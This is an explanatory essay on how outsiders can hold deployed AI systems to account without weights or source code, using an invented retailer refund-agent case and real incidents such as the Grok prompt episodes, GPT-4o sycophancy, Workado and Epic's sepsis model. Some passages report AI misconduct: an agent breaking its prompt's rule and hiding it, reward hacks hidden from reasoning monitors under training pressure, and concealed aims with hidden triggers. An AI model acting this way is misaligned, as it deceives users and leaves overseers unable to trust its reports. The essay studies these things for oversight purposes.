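# Holding deployed AI systems to account without publishing weights or source code

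## What it takes to hold a deployed AI system to account

Shops, banks, employers and public offices use AI systems to answer customers, sort applications and make small decisions without a person watching each one. Holding such a system to account means that somebody outside the company can find out what the system did, question the people responsible for it, and get a wrong put right. Many companies do not publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output, or the source code, which is the human-written program that trains, runs or surrounds a model. For many complaints, outsiders can judge the system without either, as an invented case shows.

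A woman buys a coffee machine from an online retailer on 28 November. The retailer accepts returns within thirty days, or until 31 January for anything bought in November or December. On 10 January she asks for her money back. The retailer's customer-service agent, an AI system that can look up orders and issue refunds, tells her that the return period has ended and closes the request. She complains, and the retailer replies that the agent "followed policy".

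The customer, a regulator and a court would each need different information, none of which includes the model's weights. The customer needs the purchase date and the rule that the agent applied, the name of someone who can review the refusal, and a reference number so that the reviewer opens the right conversation. A regulator would care less about her case than about whether the agent had refused everybody who bought in November, and whether the retailer had tested the agent against its own terms. A court would need the terms in force on 10 January and a trustworthy record linking them to her request and to how the agent handled it.

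The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, gives businesses a similar example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). In it, an agent does not always take an extended returns policy into account. The CMA expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly, notice the error and correct it quickly.

### Accountability and transparency

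Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to check than the everyday sense of the word, which is often little more than good behaviour. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition is not limited to them. In the refund case, the actor is the retailer, because a chat agent cannot owe an explanation or pay a fine. The software is part of the conduct that the retailer has to explain.

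Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely providing information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, which in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

This definition separates accountability from transparency. Publishing information can give a forum material to work with, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will examine the information or act on it. If the retailer stated on its website that its agent handles 97% of refund requests correctly, the woman with the coffee machine could read that and be no closer to getting her money.

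*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies Bovens's definition of accountability to AI agents and concludes that a log, the record a system makes automatically while it runs, may serve as evidence in an accountability procedure but cannot replace the procedure. The study examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring or traces of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 documents. Two clearly showed a way to undo or repair an action, and only one clearly showed a way for a person to challenge an action. That document was about designing contestable AI in general and described no running agent. These counts are poor evidence of what companies do internally, because one person did the main coding, the sample was chosen for its technical detail, and a research paper would seldom describe something like a retailer's complaints procedure.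 They do show how little an outsider can learn about remedies from the documents that describe what agents can do.

A company can also be held to account without public disclosure, and this matters more for companies with secrets. If a regulator reads a retailer's logs in confidence, finds two thousand wrongful refusals and orders repayment, it has held the retailer to account, even though the public has seen none of the logs.

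### What a deployed system consists of

*Auditable Agents* (2026) divides the job of checking an agent into reconstructing what it did, testing that against policy, and attributing responsibility. By this division, the retailer's reply is inadequate because it gives the result of the policy test without the reconstruction. Reconstructing the refusal requires examining more than the model.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction can determine who is at fault. They cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts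 of the app outside the model had elicited the content.

A deployed system is everything that produces the behaviour users see, including the human procedures around the software. Two companies usually share it. The vendor (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) builds and supplies the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use on people or tasks. Suppose the retailer, as deployer, runs the agent on its own servers and sends each message to a language model that the vendor hosts.

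| Part | In the refund case | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the customer's message and drafts the reply | Vendor |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the conversation | Vendor and retailer, each for the text it wrote |
| Tools | Programs that look up orders and issue refunds | Retailer |
| Filters | Checks that block some messages or replies | Whichever company runs them |
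| Retrieved data | The order record and the returns terms that the agent fetches | Retailer |
| Settings | The model version; the sum above which a person must approve a refund | Vendor for the version, retailer for the sum |
| Human procedures | Who reviews complaints, and what they look at | Retailer |

A fault in almost any row could have produced the refusal. The retailer may have loaded last year's terms, the order tool may have returned the wrong date, or the model may have misread the correct terms. The employee who answered the complaint may have looked only at the agent's own summary.

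Neither company can see all of this. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe the split for agents that call a hosted model. They say the vendor logs each call's input, output, time, session and customer account, but does not see the agent's tools, its actions in the outside world, or any processing of the text before it arrives. The deployer controls those. So the vendor's log could show that the model received a thirty-day rule with no mention of the extension, but not why the retailer's server sent that version or whether a refund went out later. The retailer could find out both, but might not know that the vendor had changed a filter the week before. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can also add its own system prompt and sees only its own contribution.

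Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. One remedy he describes is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it assign responsibility internally. UK consumer law does roughly this. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does as they would be for an employee, even when another company designed or provides the agent.

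That settles whom the customer should pursue, but the retailer may then have to answer for things it cannot see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowledge of risks tends to stay with individual companies in the supply chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when components from different companies interact. Legal duties to keep records can leave the same gap. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep automatic logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and only for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that probably excludes a shop's refund agent. A deployer that expects to answer for the whole system would be wise to get a contractual right to the vendor's share of the evidence before anything goes wrong.

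### Kinds of access

An outsider can examine an AI system with different levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions of these levels that most later work uses.

An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. For example, a regulator could place test orders dated in November, ask for refunds in January and count the refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least this level of access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. However, black-box access makes it hard to diagnose the cause of a failure. Casper and colleagues note that it does not let an examiner study a filter separately from the model behind it. The test orders might show that the agent wrongly refuses refunds for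 November purchases without showing why.

White-box access lets examiners see a model's weights and internal computations and train it further. They can use it to mount stronger attacks on the model's safeguards or to search for dangerous abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Developers don't have to hand over the weights to allow such tests. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which examiners can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

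Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: documents, training data, source code, deployment details, the company's internal test results and logs from the running system. It is separate from white-box access, not a stronger form of it, because someone with the complete weights and nothing else would not know which returns terms the retailer had loaded.

In the coffee machine case, the outside-the-box material matters most. The customer who was refused a refund and the customer who got one an hour later were very likely served by the same weights and code. The order and the wording of the request differed, and perhaps the terms the agent retrieved did too. White-box access matters more when a vendor makes a sweeping claim about the model, such as that it has no hidden ability to help with some dangerous task.

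In practice, access to an AI system depends more on institutional position than on need. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) summarizes who typically gets what: a company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have partial access to the internals, regulators have between partial and full access, and independent researchers and users have only black-box access.

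### Where to draw the line

Companies have three main reasons for withholding material. The first is to protect trade secrets. Vadlamani and colleagues attribute growing secrecy about data and model design to competition between AI companies. The second is security, since a thief who copies the weights has the model, and a detailed description of a safeguard helps people get round it. The third is users' privacy. The logs that would settle one customer's complaint are stored alongside thousands of other people's conversations. In a survey reported in *Accountability Capture* (2025), 41% of responses mentioned recording information about users and 29% about employees of other organisations. The same work warns that such records can assist surveillance and corporate espionage. These are strong reasons against publication, but weaker reasons against showing a particular record to a particular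 person under a duty of confidence. Companies already do this for financial auditors and prospective buyers, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. How to weigh secrecy against need depends on the claim at issue.

The line between what a company must show, and to whom, and what it may keep confidential can be called the accountability boundary. A boundary is adequate if the evidence that crosses it passes five tests:

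1. It bears on the claim in dispute.
2. It could show the claim to be false.
3. It comes from the system actually in use.
4. It reaches someone competent and independent.
5. It can lead to a consequence.

A claim about an AI system must be specific before evidence can support or refute it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether systems keep working when conditions change, requires a claim to specify what is being assessed, what behaviour is acceptable, and under which conditions. "Followed policy" specifies none of these. A claim that meets the requirement is "On 10 January the agent applied the returns terms then in force to an order placed on 28 November". This wording makes it clear that the claim concerns a single decision, so an overall accuracy score of 97% is irrelevant to it.

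Evidence can also refute the restated claim. If the log shows that the agent retrieved last year's terms, the retailer is wrong. Asking the agent to explain itself would be a much poorer test, because it might fluently cite the thirty-day rule whether or not it had consulted the right document. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, therefore separates an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of its execution, and what the agent attempted from what took effect.

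Sound evidence can also describe the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model, the software around it or both. A test in March on an updated agent is weak evidence about a refusal in January. A company could also deliberately substitute a different system during testing. Black-box results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice only if it responds to the examiner as it does to everybody else, so the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that they are guaranteed to be faithful seems too strong. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a warning, ran their emissions controls properly when the software detected a laboratory test but not on the road.

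People who could check a deployed AI system often have either the competence or the independence to do so, but not both. The vendor's engineers can read the logs but have an interest in the outcome. The customer has no reason to protect the vendor but probably couldn't understand a raw log. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine and observe a waiting period when they move between industry and audit work. These requirements would be far too much for a dispute over a single refund, where a complaints handler who did not run the agent and can see the original record may be independent enough.

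Bovens's definition requires a consequence, and the retailer could realistically face one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, since April 2025 the CMA has been able to investigate suspected breaches of consumer law, order redress and impose penalties without first going to court. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The consequence the customer seeks is smaller, the price of a coffee machine, and she can get it only if the person who reviews her complaint has the authority to overrule the agent.

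## What a system prompt, a refusal and a vendor's claim can and cannot show

Suppose the customer with the coffee machine complains again. This time the retailer sends her the agent's system prompt, which contains the line "Apply the current returns policy", and a screenshot of the agent refusing to give a caller another customer's address, to show that the system is careful. It also says that, according to the vendor, the agent handles 97% of refund requests correctly. The retailer can put all this together in an hour without revealing a trade secret, but none of it shows which returns terms the agent retrieved on 10 January.

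### System prompts

A system prompt is good evidence of what a company asked a model to do. The programmer Simon Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, reproduces a passage from the prompt that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its model Claude Opus 5. The passage concerns Anthropic's suspension of two other models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the suspension plainly and to treat the controls like any other political topic. An outsider can learn from this how Anthropic wants the model to handle a subject that affects the company's own business, then ask the model about it and compare the answer with the instructions.

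How a model responds to its instructions depends on the rest of the system. When a customer writes to the retailer's agent, software combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any retrieved documents and the customer's message into one long text. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Different weights give different probabilities for the same text, so an instruction to be friendly may produce courtesy in one version and flattery in the next. A change to a tool alters what the model receives while it works, and a filter can replace a reply after the model has written it. Some companies also use a router, a program that sends easy messages to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so different models may answer two customers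 under the same system prompt. Even an unchanged system can answer the same question differently, because the software usually picks words partly at random.

In July 2025, Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, behaved in a way that its system prompt did not explain. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, he got a long comparison with a table. He had also persuaded Grok to print its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. Outsiders had little else to go on, because xAI had launched the model without a system card, the technical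 description that AI companies usually publish with a new model (The Journal, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*). A few days later, xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match their views. The cause was the way the trained model used a search tool, which nobody could have found by reading the prompt.

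OpenAI had a more serious problem of this sort in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

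OpenAI traced the fault to training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Somebody who read the system prompt every day that week would have noticed the Sunday edit, which was a remedy, but could not have found the cause. Companies often patch a training fault by adding a line to the prompt because that is much quicker than retraining, so a suspicious line in a prompt's history may be a response to a problem rather than its source.

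A model may also disobey its prompt. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, taken from an official tutorial, whose system prompt contained an explicit rule. After a tool returned an unexpected response, the model broke the rule and hid this from the user, although nobody had attacked the system. In its written reasoning, the model had noted both the rule and the permitted alternative of declining. This was one agent in one situation, but it shows that putting a rule in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

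### Published prompts and running prompts

The system prompt a company publishes may not be the one its model receives. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their main system prompts. Anthropic's published prompts covered Claude's website and mobile apps but not the programming interface (API) through which other businesses use the model, and Willison had pointed out that they also left out the descriptions of the model's tools. By April 2026 Willison counted Anthropic as the only major AI company publishing its chat products' prompts, although xAI's collection was still online.

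Deployers may also be unable to see all the text a model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without supplying a system prompt, and got the right answer, so some text he had not written must have reached the model. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave him the date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden text without replacing it. A retailer that built its agent on such a model could publish its entire prompt and still disclose only part of what the model receives.

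xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after one of them went wrong. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. It affected the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about matters as remote as business software received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process. It promised extra checks and a monitoring team working round the clock, and it began posting the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It did not say who had made the edit, what the new wording was or how it had got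 through. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

The new arrangement was first seriously tested within two months. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Willison connected the two events, as most readers would. His best guess was that this line and the one before it, about distrusting viewpoints from the media, were the root of the problem.

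xAI blamed different text. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. They remained live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations", which means that they took parts of the instructions away to see what changed, and they identified three sets of lines as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply as a human would, keeping things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok went along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

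Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published for the public to check, although xAI itself said the line had helped cause the episode. The omission could have happened without bad faith. Willison thought that xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he advised it to publish each prompt automatically when it goes into service. Even then, the published text might still be incomplete, because the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, lists the collection's main language as Jinja, which is used to write templates that other code fills in before the text reaches a model.

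Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation either. The programmer Ian Bicking, in a comment that Willison quotes, had already called it "very credulous" to blame the episode on a prompt update, since a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism. He and xAI could both be right. If removing a line stops the behaviour, the line helped to cause it in that model, but the same line might have done nothing to a model with different training. A regulator asking whether xAI had taken enough care would therefore want to know about the training too.

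To settle a dispute about a prompt, a forum needs the full text that reached the model in the conversation at issue, including anything the vendor added. It also needs the model version, the tools and filters in use at the time, and some proof that these are the ones that ran. If a company blames particular lines in the prompt, an outside examiner can choose inputs for the company to run both with and without those lines, and can see the outputs without seeing the weights.

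### Refusals

Unlike a prompt, a refusal is evidence of something the system did. The retailer's screenshot shows that the agent once declined to give out an address, but a single refusal can't show how often the agent declines. If it disclosed addresses in half of such conversations, the retailer could still choose a screenshot from the other half to send.

The screenshot also shows only one wording in one language. The agent might respond differently to a longer message or to the same request in Polish, and Willison's experience with "you" and "one" suggests that even a small rewording can change the response. People can also circumvent safeguards, so a refusal of an ordinary request is weak evidence about what a determined person could obtain.

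An examiner also has to include requests that the system ought to grant, because counting correct refusals does not reveal wrongful ones. An agent that refused every question about addresses would do perfectly in the retailer's demonstration, but it would also turn away a customer who wanted to check where her own parcel was going. The decision of 10 January was an error of this kind, since the agent refused a refund that it should have granted.

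The cause of a refusal is also not obvious from the outside. The model may have declined, a filter may have stopped the reply, or something may have broken. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of the chatbot, would not show its system prompt. The user asked whether this was because the prompt explicitly forbade revealing it, and the chatbot answered "Yes". That looked like a reversal, because an xAI employee had earlier written that the company deliberately did not protect its prompts. Willison then added an update saying that the cause might be a display fault that hid text containing certain formatting tags. In a second update, he raised the possibility that a prompt obtained by another user belonged to the ordinary Grok 4 and that Heavy had found it through a search, and he concluded that outsiders could not tell.

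To establish more than an anecdote, an examiner would send the system in use varied requests, in several wordings and languages, including some it should grant. The logs should then show which component stopped each refused request. A single observation is much stronger evidence when it contradicts a claim. If the retailer says that its agent never discloses addresses, one disclosure disproves that. When a company itself refuses to disclose evidence, the legal effect depends on the forum.

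### A model's account of its own reasons

When a model is asked why it refused, its answer may be false, as Grok 4 Heavy's "Yes" may well have been. In May 2025, VentureBeat reported, Grok's replies to users attributed the South Africa episode to "some rogue employee at xAI", which went further than the company's own statement. The chatbot probably had no information about who edited its prompt, and its explanation may have drawn on posts on X.

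A model generates an explanation of its decision in the same way as any other text, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to match the process that led to the decision. The reasoning many models write before they answer is better evidence because it can influence the answer, but it can still leave out something important.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and looked for "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts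 in the solutions became 26% more frequent, so somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, so we cannot infer from the percentages how often Gemini 4 Argon omits something, let alone how often a shop's refund agent does. But even before the pressure took effect, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine.

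Besides looking at the log, the person reviewing the coffee machine complaint can check the agent's account by rerunning the request with only the purchase date changed. If the agent says it refused because of the date but refuses whatever the date is, the date was not the reason.

### Vendors' claims

When a company states a figure in public, others can at least test it. Workado, an American company, advertised a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and said it was 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged the claim in April 2025.

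In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for its claim of over 98% accuracy in detecting all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users were submitting marketing copy, and that the model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. Workado settled, so these remain allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

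Testers need only black-box access to produce a figure like the 53%, and that figure alone casts doubt on the advertisement. Evidence about the training data helps explain the failure.

Vendors can get a high score by choosing what to test. A detector built for essays might well score 98% on essays. That score would be accurate for essays but a poor guide to how the detector does on marketing copy. Similarly, a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a hospital software company, did worse at an outside hospital than Epic had reported. Vendors can also run many tests and report the best result. If a company tried twenty detectors that only guessed, each on fifty texts, the best would typically get about 63% right.

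Tests can be selective without anyone intending it. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its automated tests "generally looked good" and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively. An outsider who saw only the scores would probably have approved the release too. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the results generalise and whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

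A vendor's claim is also weak when it relies on a measure that nobody has defined, such as "accuracy". Even the FTC's own documents describe the same 53% accuracy figure differently. Its press release applies the figure to "general-purpose content", while its formal notice applies it to AI-generated text that is not academic. If every text in the test came from an AI, then 53% is the share of AI texts that the tool detected. It would not show how often the tool labels human writing as AI-written, and a tool that labelled everything as AI-written would score 100%.

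The retailer's 97% figure has the same defect. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 refund requests, and its only errors were wrongly refusing 30 of the 40 requests for purchases under the extended Christmas terms. It would be 97% accurate overall but would have failed three-quarters of the customers in this woman's position. The vendor may also have counted a request as "correctly" handled whenever the customer did not write back.

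It also matters which version the vendor tested. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT, all under one name, and admitted that its notes on the April update did not say enough about what had changed. A score for "GPT-4o" from that year means little without a date. The retailer's figure could come from October, before anyone had loaded the Christmas terms. It could also describe the vendor's model on its own, without the retailer's order tool and documents. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system by one part of it.

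The order against Workado is a reasonable guide to the evidence a vendor should have for a claim. The company may say how well its detection products work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making the claim. The FTC's summary of the order includes no requirement to publish weights or source code. An outsider judging a claim like the retailer's would ask for the date and version, how the vendor chose the cases, what counted as an error and how many other tests it ran. The vendor's result for the affected group matters more than its average result, and an independent tester's result is better than either.

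### Following up a lead

For these reasons, a system prompt, a refusal or a vendor's claim is not enough on its own, but each is still worth examining. An outsider can do so with little effort, often within minutes, long before anybody could arrange an audit.

Published prompts have helped outsiders notice faults. In April 2026 OpenAI released a prompt for its model GPT-5.5 as part of Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the prompt twice instructed the model not to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. After several days of public speculation, OpenAI explained that it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors involving creatures while training the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality. "From there, the goblins spread", in the company's words, quoted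 in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added the instruction as a patch. Readers of the prompt had found a real fault, but they needed the company to explain its cause.

Even xAI's incomplete history of its prompts was useful in July 2025, because Willison could use it to establish that the line the company blamed was missing from it. He could not have done this for the six companies that published nothing. Workado's advertisement also helped the FTC, since "98 percent" is much easier to test than "highly accurate".

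The retailer's prompt is also a lead. The instruction "Apply the current returns policy" does not show that the agent applied the right terms, but it gives the person reviewing the complaint a reason to ask which document the system treated as current on 10 January.

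## Choosing the least intrusive evidence that can test a claim

The person reviewing the coffee machine complaint wants to know which returns terms the agent retrieved on 10 January. One entry in the retailer's log would show this. The reviewer could also demand the whole log, the vendor's source code and the weights, but that would start months of argument with the vendor over evidence the reviewer doesn't need.

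Some claims need much more evidence. If the vendor says its model has no concealed aims, nobody can check that by reading one conversation. An outsider needs a way to start with the least intrusive evidence and to recognise when to ask for more.

### A six-step procedure

1. Write the claim so that it could be false. Name the system and version, the period, the people affected and the result that would count as failure.
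2. List the observations that would refute it.
3. Find the least revealing evidence that would contain those observations if the claim were false.
4. Estimate the harm if that evidence reached the wrong people.
5. Choose who will see it and under what safeguards.
6. Ask for more only if the question is still open.

In the refund case, the first two steps reduce what the reviewer needs to request. The claim that the agent followed policy would be false if the agent had applied last year's terms or misread a date. Neither mistake would be visible in the weights, so the reviewer has no reason to ask for them. The log entry contains the customer's own order and a returns policy that the retailer already publishes, so showing it to the reviewer does almost no harm.

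A claim about many cases also needs a pass mark. Owotogbe and colleagues include one in their definition of a testable claim, and they warn that evidence gathered under one condition does not carry over to others. The two sides should agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a company that scores 91% could set the pass mark at 90% afterward.

For the third step, it helps to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. A staff manual, for example, reads the same whether or not anyone follows it.

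At the sixth step, the choice of evidence depends on why the question is still open. More detail may help if the evidence is ambiguous, but more of the same kind won't help if the outsider suspects that somebody has doctored it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that logs are ordinary files, which somebody can rewrite to show events that never happened. Source code would not remove that suspicion, but a log that the company cannot alter without being detected would.

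The company can steer the choice of evidence because it knows what records exist and the outsider usually doesn't. An easy remedy is to ask first for an index of the logs, test reports and change records, with dates but no contents. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming those the company picked. They would base the level of access on the audit's scope and how much confidence people want from it.

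### Matching evidence to claims

The table applies the first three steps to seven kinds of claim. The right-hand column lists evidence that companies often offer but that cannot establish on its own whether the claim is true.

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | Evidence that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: "The agent decides at least 95% of refund requests correctly" | A sample of real requests that an outsider draws and checks against the terms, with results for each group of customers | The vendor's average score on its own test; the weights |
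| Equal treatment: "Customers who write in Polish get the same decisions as those who write in English" | Pairs of requests that differ only in language; past decisions compared by group | A statement that the system ignores nationality |
| Cause of one decision: "The agent refused because the order was too old" | The log of that conversation and the documents retrieved; a rerun with only the date changed | Overall accuracy; the agent's own explanation |
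| Cause of an incident: "A faulty order tool caused the wrongful refusals" | Logs and change records from the time; reruns with and without the fault | A test of today's version; a public apology that names a culprit |
| No hidden objective: "The model pursues no aim that it conceals" | Varied tests of behaviour, inspection of the model's internals and training records, which can refute the claim but not prove it | The model's denial; any number of ordinary conversations |
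| A safeguard works: "Nobody can trick the agent into giving out an address" | Sustained attempts by skilled testers on the system in use, with logs of what stopped each one | One refusal; a description of the filter |
| Policy was followed: "The agent applied the terms in force on 10 January" | The dated terms and the log of what the agent retrieved and did | The system prompt; the policy document alone |

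The weights are in the right-hand column for accuracy because nobody can determine a model's error rate by inspecting billions of numbers. Someone has to run the model on real cases and count the mistakes, which they can do without having the weights.

Testing a claim of equal treatment requires comparing cases, because even a complete view of one case doesn't show how others were treated. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of American car dealers in which women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men who used the same negotiating strategy. Each buyer saw every step of their own negotiation but could not have known from it that others got better prices. Casper and colleagues warn that an AI system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without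 fixing the flaw. The examiner should therefore keep the paired test cases secret until the test is over.

A single conversation in which a model acts on a concealed aim would refute a vendor's claim that the model has no hidden objectives. Even a million conversations without such behaviour would not prove the claim, because the trigger might be a phrase that no tester typed. Inspecting the model's internals helps, but no existing method can rule out every concealed aim. A vendor would do better to make a narrower claim, such as that a named team searched for particular behaviours by stated methods and found none.

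### A worked case: Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the hospital software company Epic released a model to predict it. The software regularly gave each patient a risk score, and a high score could alert staff. Epic reported an AUC ("area under the curve") between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

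Anyone testing this figure first has to define sepsis and decide how early the model must detect it, since a warning is of little use after a doctor has started treatment. Low scores for patients who later developed sepsis would count against the claim, as would high scores for patients who did not. Hospitals that used the model already had the scores and outcomes in their records, so Epic did not have to reveal anything. The main risk in using these records was to patients' privacy, and a hospital's own researchers could do the work under its usual research rules.

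In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and caught only 33% (its sensitivity), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Of the cases it caught, only 183 were patients whom staff had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

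The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained there that the figures differed because Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He thought this definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about the first step of the procedure, because Epic had never tied its figure to a definition that both sides accepted.

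A second Michigan study found that the model's performance depended on when it made its predictions. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that, among 77,000 adult patients, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted every prediction. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

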